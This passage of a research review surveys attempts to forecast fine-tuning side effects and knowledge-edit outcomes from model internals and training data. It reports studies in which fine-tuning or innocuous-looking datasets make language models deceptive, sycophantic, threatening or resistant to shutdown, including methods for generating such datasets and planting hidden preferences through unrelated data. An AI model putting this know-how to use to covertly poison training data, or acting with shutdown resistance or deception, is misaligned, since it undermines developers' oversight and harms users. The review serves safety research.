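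They found a similar result in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve step by step, with 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one type of shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

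These experiments examined the models' outputs, not their internals, so they can't show whether a new circuit formed. Also, the starting model failing a problem 1,024 times doesn't mean it could never solve it. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 1,024 about 90% of the time.

The original training strongly affected what models could learn through reinforcement learning. Models developed many shortcuts only if they had seen shortening steps in unbroken sequences. A model that had seen about as many of these steps, but more scattered, developed few. So the original model may contain evidence about which strategies will emerge, even when those strategies are new, but nobody has yet tested whether its internals predict them.

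### Emergent misalignment and shared heads

For safety, the most worrying effects of fine-tuning are those that spread beyond the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Other researchers later produced this emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

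Such different datasets might produce misbehaviour in different ways, or they might all act on the same part of the model. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models had similar directions for misalignment in their activations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same attention heads were involved as well. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and searched for the heads in four steps:

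1. For each copy, they subtracted the average activation on good answers from the average on misaligned answers to the same 50 questions. This gave a direction for misalignment.
2. They patched the output of one head from the fine-tuned copy into the original model.
3. They measured how far this moved the original model's activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.
4. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and ranked them.

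Three heads were among the top five in every copy. If the rankings were random, even one such head would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. Some agreement is expected, though, because the copies come from the same original model and the heads just below layer 23 affect that layer most directly.

Haseeb and Tahir then ran each copy on new questions, replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model's heads. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

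| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads reverted | With random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Reverting the heads didn't make the answers less coherent, so the drop in misbehaviour wasn't simply the result of breaking the models. The drop was large for finance and sports but modest for medical advice, where most of the misbehaviour remained. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one copy to another, the transplanted outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

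The test used only nine questions and one original model, so the exact percentages may not replicate. It also doesn't show what these heads did before fine-tuning. They might already have helped to represent harmful characters, or they might just be easy to change.

Still, any two of the copies shared seven of their top ten heads, so a researcher could try to predict from the medical and financial copies which heads would matter in the sports copy before training it. This would not predict whether a new dataset causes misalignment, which is a harder and more disputed problem.

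### Traits that form early in pretraining

If fine-tuning draws on harmful characters the model can already represent, those representations should exist before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B for representations of four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), rudeness and humour.

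The checkpoints couldn't yet follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had them continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who was either malicious or harmless. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't match the intended character. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text as a direction for the trait, known as a persona vector.

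Useful persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method for finding them works only once a model can write coherently. After 12 billion tokens, the vector for evil was about as effective as it ever became, while the one for humour had little effect even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the fully fine-tuned chat model, though fine-tuning changed how strongly the model responded to them. It responded less to the vectors for evil and sycophancy, mostly because of the stage in which developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

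The directions did change during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones. That is still much higher than random vectors would typically have in a space with thousands of dimensions, so adding an early vector to the activation also moves it about 30% as far along the final one. This may be why early vectors work and why later ones tend to work better.

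The result was less consistent in a second model, Apertus-8B. Vectors for evil taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model, although vectors for other traits mostly still worked.

These experiments show that a finished model still responds to directions from its early training, which is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't build such traits from nothing. They don't show that the model uses those directions when it misbehaves without steering. Persona vectors are attractive for forecasting because researchers can calculate them before fine-tuning begins. But researchers can't tell just from the existence of a direction for evil whether a particular dataset will push the model along it.

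### Reading the training topic afterwards

Once fine-tuning is over, comparing the two models can reveal a lot about what it involved. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to do this without seeing the training data. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

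average difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

at the middle layer. They then converted this difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever had changed.

The related words often made the training topic obvious. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the same model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it responded with advice to triple the risk. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its related words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

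The method worked on many of the 33 fine-tuned models in the study, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

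This method identifies changes after fine-tuning rather than forecasting them, because calculating the difference requires the fine-tuned model. It could help an auditor who suspects that a developer has concealed what a model was trained on. Using it to prevent a bad outcome would require fine-tuning at least a trial copy first.

The traces may also be specific to narrow datasets. Every example in such a dataset shares a theme, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that theme, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on other text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, but it sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well.

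Developers usually fine-tune chat models on much more varied data, so the method might reveal less about them. The same concern applies to research on emergent misalignment, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found these biases in models trained on the same kinds of medical, financial and sports advice that Haseeb and Tahir used. Some of what those models share may come from their narrow training rather than from misalignment.

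## Can the unintended effects of fine-tuning be forecast before training?

Developers usually discover the side effects of fine-tuning after training the model, and sometimes after releasing it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made the model more dishonest. A forecast made before training can use only the candidate dataset and the original model. Some researchers run the data through the original model and forecast the effects from its activations. Others have an AI system read the data.

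### Adding the data to the model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the forecasting task Data2Behavior in *From Data to Behavior*. Their hardest cases come from subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a model instructed to love pandas continues lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists names the panda as its favourite animal more often. The paper uses four such datasets, with hidden preferences for pandas, Ronald Reagan, the UK and New York City. People and language models had screened out any examples that seemed related to the preference.

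Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the training examples and record its activation at the last token of each, at every layer.
2. Average these activations over the dataset, separately for each layer.
3. Ask the original model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. While it answers, add the averages to its activations: new activation = activation + α × average. The number α sets the strength.
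4. Count how often the answers mention pandas. That share is the forecast.

This is a kind of steering. Researchers usually get a steering direction by subtracting the average activation on a contrasting kind of text, but Wang and colleagues don't, so their average also includes the format of the data and everything else the examples share.

For pandas, the forecast took about 7 minutes of computing on Qwen3-14B, compared with 42 minutes for fine-tuning. These are the shares of answers that mentioned each preference:

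| Hidden preference | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but did not predict that the model would mention him almost every time, and the one for New York was completely wrong. The average error was 40.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 46 points that would have resulted from assuming fine-tuning would change nothing.

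The failure on New York probably had little to do with the hidden preference. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the preference also reduced mentions of New York, to 0.8%. This kind of training apparently made the model name the city less often, and the hidden preference made up very little of the loss. The method also missed this effect, forecasting no notable change from the ordinary data.

### Choosing the strength

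The forecast depends on α, and the method doesn't relate α to the amount of training. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and write that they chose "the best result". If "best" meant closest to the fine-tuned model's result, they needed that result before they could choose α. Their appendix describes a rule that a developer could apply before training, which is to use the largest α that brings out the trait while the model still writes coherently.

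Even this rule will tend to forecast increases and miss decreases like the one for New York, because it selects for the strongest expression of a trait. It also limits how large an increase the method can forecast. In a test with 128 of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.2% at α = 1 and 20.0% at α = 2, then fell to 11.6% at α = 3 as the answers turned into repetitive nonsense. No setting came close to 98.4%. The same thing may have happened with pandas on the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where the forecast was 23.2% and the true figure was 63.4%.

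Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training. The original model did so 40.8% of the time.

| Training data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Harmless instructions, safety topics | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

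All four forecasts correctly showed an increase. But the forecast risk was higher for both instruction datasets than for both code datasets, when the code datasets were actually riskier. The insecure code had the lowest forecast risk, so a developer using the forecasts to pick the safest of the four datasets would have chosen it.

For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting the average had almost the same effect as adding it, with rates of 48.0% and 47.3% respectively. Adding random vectors lowered the rate, so not every disturbance makes the model less safe. But if opposite changes to the activations have the same effect, the direction of the average can't indicate where training will push the model. The results for the other instruction dataset made more sense, since the rate rose only when Wang and colleagues added the average.

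The false-alarm rate is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues recorded a forecast for a hidden preference as zero if it differed from the original model's rate by less than a threshold. All four forecasts for ordinary data became zeros, so the results contain no false alarms, but they don't show how close the method came to raising one. The threshold varies between models and tasks, and a developer would have to know the right one for a new model in advance.

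### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Emergent misalignment affects a model's answers to some questions much more than to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and scored its answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. Answers to one version of a question about making money quickly averaged 74, while answers to several other questions averaged over 99.

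Zhang and colleagues tried to predict these differences from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They recorded the activation a on each question, chose 150 random directions d, and calculated (a · d)² for each direction. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the fine-tuned model's scores from these 150 numbers. On held-out questions, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24 points to 16.

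The original model's activations contain information about where the damage will appear. However, the regression learns from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so developers can't use it until they have trained the model and tested it on a few hundred questions. To forecast the damage before training, they would need a regression fitted on one fine-tuned model to work for a different dataset, and Zhang and colleagues found that different datasets damage different questions. They also didn't test a regression fitted only to the wording of the questions. Some questions invite harmful answers more than others, and a predictor might detect that from the text alone.

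A second measurement comes closer to a forecast. Zhang and colleagues took the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning and found the 128 directions along which they varied most. They then calculated how much of each test question's activation lay along those directions. The larger this overlap, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the activations of the question and the training prompts. In the middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity on average, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%.

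Developers can calculate the overlap before training. It predicts which questions the model will process differently, but not whether its answers to them will be harmful. Whether they are harmful also depends on what the training answers teach, and the overlap uses only the prompts.

Bergen and colleagues' *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses internals to forecast the effects of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Alignment Forecasting*, discussed below, Bergen and colleagues predict which behaviours this training will produce using probes and sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into recognisable features). They also use these tools to change what the model learns from the pairs. In principle, the approach suits preference data well, because the worse answer in each pair provides the contrast that Data2Behavior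 lacks.

### Reading the data

Reading the fine-tuning data doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. It covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and resisting shutdown. A typical question is whether fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on sycophantic business advice will make it more deceptive.

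Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, with one misaligned option per question. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than the drift they saw when they fine-tuned the same model on harmless questions and answers.

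The test is demanding because the forecasters learned from 12 weaker models and had to predict results for the five strongest models on datasets they hadn't seen. Some of those datasets were harmless, and others were ordinary chat data with sycophantic answers mixed in. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases.

Chen and colleagues' best forecaster combines four signals:

- **Base rate.** How often this failure mode emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
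- **Coherence.** An AI agent examines the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model uses the report to rate, from 0 to 100, how coherently the data push towards this failure mode.
- **Breadth.** The highest coherence rating the dataset receives for any of the 16 failure modes. Chen and colleagues include it because data that strongly encourage one kind of misbehaviour often lead to others.
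- **Prior tendency.** How often the target model chooses the misaligned options before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average,

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × prior tendency,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If every signal is average, the probability is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%. If the base rate is also one standard deviation higher, it reaches 71%. Coherence has a negative weight, but it is almost identical to breadth (their correlation is 0.97), so a larger positive weight on breadth can offset it. Leaving coherence out made no real difference.

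Chen and colleagues mainly scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
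| Base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Four signals combined by regression | 0.801 |

The frontier models did worse than a simple count of how often each failure had emerged before. Much of their disadvantage came from missing information. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the same four signals as the regression, it ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were less accurate.

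The base rate for a failure mode is the same for every dataset, so it can't help choose between them, and it scores exactly 0.5 among cases with the same failure mode. Adding prior tendency raises the score to 0.70, and adding the two signals from the data improves the forecast further, to 0.79.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the signals could help clean up training data by using them to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary chat examples before fine-tuning. Training on the full set added 1.28 percentage points of misalignment to GPT-4.1. Targeted removal reduced this to 1.17 points, while removing 244 examples at random reduced it to 0.73. Targeted removal beat random removal on two other models. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, it had no clear benefit over leaving the data alone. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, so its AUROC may be a poor guide to how well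 it would predict misbehaviour in open conversation.

### Comparing the two approaches

The results for Data2Behavior and the combined forecaster can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues predicted how often a model would mention something or give an unsafe answer, while Chen and colleagues predicted whether a failure would pass a threshold. Most of Wang and colleagues' preference data had no visible connection to the effect, but Chen and colleagues wrote many of their datasets to contain a flaw that a careful reader could find. The two studies also used different models.

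Chen and colleagues say they couldn't run Data2Behavior on the proprietary models in their test because it needs activations. They offer the prior tendency as the closest substitute they could run, but it scored only 0.410 on its own. It is a poor substitute because it doesn't use the training data. Researchers could still run Data2Behavior on most of the benchmark, since four of the five test models, all except GPT-4.1, have downloadable weights.

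The combined forecaster mostly rates how dangerous a dataset is in general, because three of its four signals are the same for every target model and the fourth has little effect. Yet when Chen and colleagues broke down the variation in their training results, up to 40% of it depended on the particular combination of model and dataset. Some of that is noise, but a forecast based on the model's own response to the data might capture the rest.

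### How stable is emergent misalignment?

A forecast is only useful if repeating the training would produce roughly the same effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if, when completing sentences on subjects such as betrayal, it did significantly worse than a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They ran the experiment with two seeds per model.

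Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed, so the right forecast for them is a probability. When Schreiber and Goldstein used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. Medical advice is closer than insecure code is to the subjects of the test, which includes questions about harm and human safety.

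Model size, which anyone can look up, was a fairly good predictor. Its correlation with the severity of misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code (with GPT-4o included) and 0.90 for medical advice.

The length of training also mattered. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, and significant misalignment appeared only later. In the seven coding runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average, though these checkpoints may still have been affected. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding performance. Stopping early was much less effective with medical advice, because misalignment appeared when the models had learned only 39% of the task on average.

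The same model and dataset can therefore give different results under different training settings. Data2Behavior doesn't account for the number of steps or the learning rate. The strength α might stand in for them, but someone would first have to measure how α relates to the amount of training. Chen and colleagues used one set of training settings for each model, so their forecaster couldn't learn how changing the settings affects the results.

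Surface features of the data can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned a second time. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model. A forecast based only on the meaning of the advice would probably have missed the effect of length.

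Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of when misalignment begins. Earlier work had reported that the weights added during fine-tuning suddenly change direction at that point. To test this, they compared the weights at each step with those five steps before and five steps after. If training is moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and their cosine similarity is −1. If it reverses, the similarity is +1. The similarity spiked at step 200 of the first round, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later rounds. The size of the gradients was no more reliable. The study covered one model trained on one subject, so the sign reported earlier may still exist elsewhere, but developers can't assume it will appear in a new run.

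Most studies measure misalignment by asking a small set of open questions and having a language model judge the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the resulting rate depends on the questions, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. It excludes questions from the same field as the training data and checks whether the model has simply become less capable. They applied it to eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. A forecast that a model will be "20% misaligned" therefore means little unless it specifies the behaviour and the test.

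### Side effects that readers miss

The datasets in AlignmentForecastBench that target a failure mode contain identifiable examples of it. Side effects are harder for a reader to predict when the data have no obvious flaw, and until recently researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets with surprising effects. Ye and colleagues built a system to find many more. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking as if it were the 19th century. For each, they searched for small datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce the behaviour in models trained on them.

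One of their methods works like evolution. A language model writes descriptions of possible datasets. The system generates about 150 examples from each description and fine-tunes a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. It keeps the descriptions whose datasets produce the behaviour, look natural and don't reveal the effect to other language models. It then makes small changes to these descriptions and repeats the process.

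Another method trains a model to rewrite ordinary examples, and rewards it according to how much one training step on each rewritten example would raise the probability of answers that show the behaviour. This reward relies on the same kind of gradient calculation as influence functions. It is a small forecast from the model's internals, and it was good enough to help find datasets whose effects readers missed.

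Ye and colleagues rechecked the candidates with a stronger judge and kept 6,575 datasets. One contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly. Three language models were each asked to pick the intended behaviour from the list of eight, and all three failed on 20% of the datasets.

Ye and colleagues then gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who had to choose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Many datasets produced several behaviours, so there was often more than one right answer:

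| | Any behaviour the dataset produces | The intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only a little better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% is less impressive than it looks, because 67% of these datasets made the fine-tuned model resist shutdown. Always predicting shutdown resistance would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it didn't choose the intended behaviour. Its 57% on the intended behaviour is better evidence that it detected something in the data that people missed.

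The side effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models from the Llama and Qwen families on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets produced the intended behaviour in all five. This suggests that most of the effects come from the data rather than one model's peculiarities, which favours forecasting from the data. But the share was 84% for datasets whose effects the language models had predicted correctly and only 53% for those that all three had missed, so the effects that are hardest to see in the data also seem to depend more on the model.

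Ye and colleagues searched for data whose effects would surprise readers, so ordinary training data should cause fewer surprises than theirs. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the fine-tuning with the same model and data. Because they found the datasets with a small open model, researchers could test with little compute whether its activations or gradients reveal effects that readers miss. Researchers would also need ordinary datasets without these effects to count false alarms.

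## Does locating a fact in a model predict what an edit will do?

The effects of model editing should be easier to predict than those of fine-tuning, because the person making an edit chooses which weights to change. The best-known methods first find where the model stores a fact, then edit the weights there. If this approach is sound, knowing where a fact is stored should help predict whether an edit will work.

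### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where a model recalls a fact. Take the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle". The method runs the model on it in three ways:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the sentence, and the researchers save all its activations.
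2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about.
3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise, but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information about the answer.

They repeat the third run for every layer and token. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

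tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.40, its tracing effect would be 43%.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They unexpectedly found a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, well before the model produces its answer. Restoring the output of the neurons there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. They concluded that neurons in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject at the last token of the name, and that attention heads later copy the relevant part to the end of the sentence.

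### The ROME edit

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can move the Space Needle to Paris by changing one weight matrix in one layer. The matrix W turns the activity of that layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the model's running total. ROME treats it as a memory that returns a value when given a key:

- The key k is the neurons' average activity at the last token of "Space Needle", over about 50 short random openings to the sentence.
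- The new value v is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's usual output. An optimiser finds it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".

ROME then changes the matrix so that k returns v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C describes which patterns of neuron activity are common in ordinary text, and ROME uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended.

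The formula also gives the immediate side effect on any other key k′. The layer's output for k′ changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

If the second factor is 0.1 for another landmark, the edit changes the output for that landmark by a tenth as much as for the Space Needle. But later layers process this output further, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether the model's answer changes.

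Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that models initially consider unlikely. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. For nearby subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, the true answer had to stay more probable than the new one.

| Model | Edit | New answer preferred | Same, after rewording | Nearby subjects correct |
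|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-J | None | 16% | 19% | 83% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100% | 99% | 79% |

ROME edits also generalised best in the middle layers, where average tracing effects were strong. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

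### Does the traced layer matter?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether tracing a fact reveals where to edit it, since a match between two averages doesn't show this. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by the share it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. If the new answer is "Paris" and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.95, the score is 0.94/0.99, or 95%.

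If tracing identifies the right layer, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variation in success each piece of information explained:

| Information used | Variation explained |
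|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. This result alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain.

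However, the finding held up in conditions with more variation. Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and success measures based on rewording and nearby subjects. They also changed the goal of the edit, for instance to erasing "Seattle" or making it more probable. Across these goals and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the task closely copied causal tracing, by training the model to answer "Seattle" even when the subject was noisy. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

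Part of the problem may be that the traced location changes with the wording of the prompt, even though the place where a fact is stored should not. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Seattle" to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown".

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in another. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the answer depends on the final total. Suppose the layers that normally recall the fact put "Seattle" 6 points ahead of "Paris". An edit in an earlier or later layer that adds 10 points to "Paris" puts it 4 points ahead, even though the original information is still there.

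Later evidence supports this explanation. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and a related method, MEMIT, suppress the original knowledge without erasing it. Both rely on a small, shared set of weights, and removing that set from the edited weights can undo the edits. Blocking the set before an edit lowered the edit's success rate from 98% to 38%. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that return to the old answer when the prompt mentions it, which is easier to explain if the old fact is still stored.

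Causal tracing was still useful for designing ROME. Tracing effects were large at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens. Tracing also gave a reason to edit the neurons, but attention heads can show large effects too, and editing experiments were needed to show that the neurons were the better target. Hase and colleagues add that nobody had tested the choice of token fact by fact, so the evidence for it is also an average over many facts.

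### Predicting whether an edit will work

Developers may not need to locate each fact separately before editing it. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), editing a single well-chosen layer worked almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On one dataset, Llama-2-7B scored 96.7% with a fixed layer and 96.9% with the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were 6 to 8 percentage points, on a dataset of biographies. The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models.

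Datta and colleagues also found a way to choose the layer without making any edits. For each layer, they calculate the gradients of the loss on the old answer and on the new one with respect to that layer's weights. They take the dot product of the two gradients, sum it over a sample of facts, and choose the layer with the highest total. On GPT-2 XL, this method's overall score was about 2% higher on average than causal tracing's. Across three models, it beat randomly chosen layers by about 9%. Causal tracing also beat random choice, so it gives some information about which layers are good to edit in general.

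The simplest alternative is to try every layer on a sample of facts and keep the best one. This needs no theory of where facts are stored, but the gradient method was 30 to more than 60 times faster.

How well tracing identifies a good layer to edit also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with editing success across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well across a much wider range of layers.

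### Predicting whether related facts will change

If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris in a model, the model's answer for its country should change to France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that direct edits typically succeeded more than 90% of the time, while success on the implied facts rarely exceeded 50%.

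Qin and colleagues tried to predict which implied facts would change after an edit. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between two gradients in the unedited model, one for the probability of the original fact and one for the probability of the implied fact. If the gradients are similar, changing one fact should change the other too. In tests with GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, GradSim's correlation with success on implied facts reached 0.85. However, the results formed a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures, so GradSim may be better at separating those groups than at ranking facts within them.

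GradSim also doesn't account for logic. Qin and colleagues found high similarity between a fact and its negation, and edited models often gave the new answer to both. In the Space Needle example, the edited model would complete "The Space Needle is not in" with "Paris". A high score therefore predicts that a change will spread, including to statements it shouldn't affect. On the benchmark's tests of facts that should stay the same, GradSim did not correlate significantly with the change in the model's answers.

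Newer editing methods still have trouble changing the facts that should change with an edit and preserving the ones that shouldn't. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost. ROME lost 65.9% of the facts that should have stayed the same. This result and its good results on CounterFact can both hold because CounterFact checks other subjects, while RippleEdits includes other facts about the same subject, such as the Space Needle's architect.

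ROME's design helps explain why those facts are vulnerable. ROME takes its key from the end of the name "Space Needle", before the model has read whether the question is about the building's city or its architect. The model therefore retrieves nearly the same edited value for both questions, and that value has to contain the new city without losing the other information about the building.

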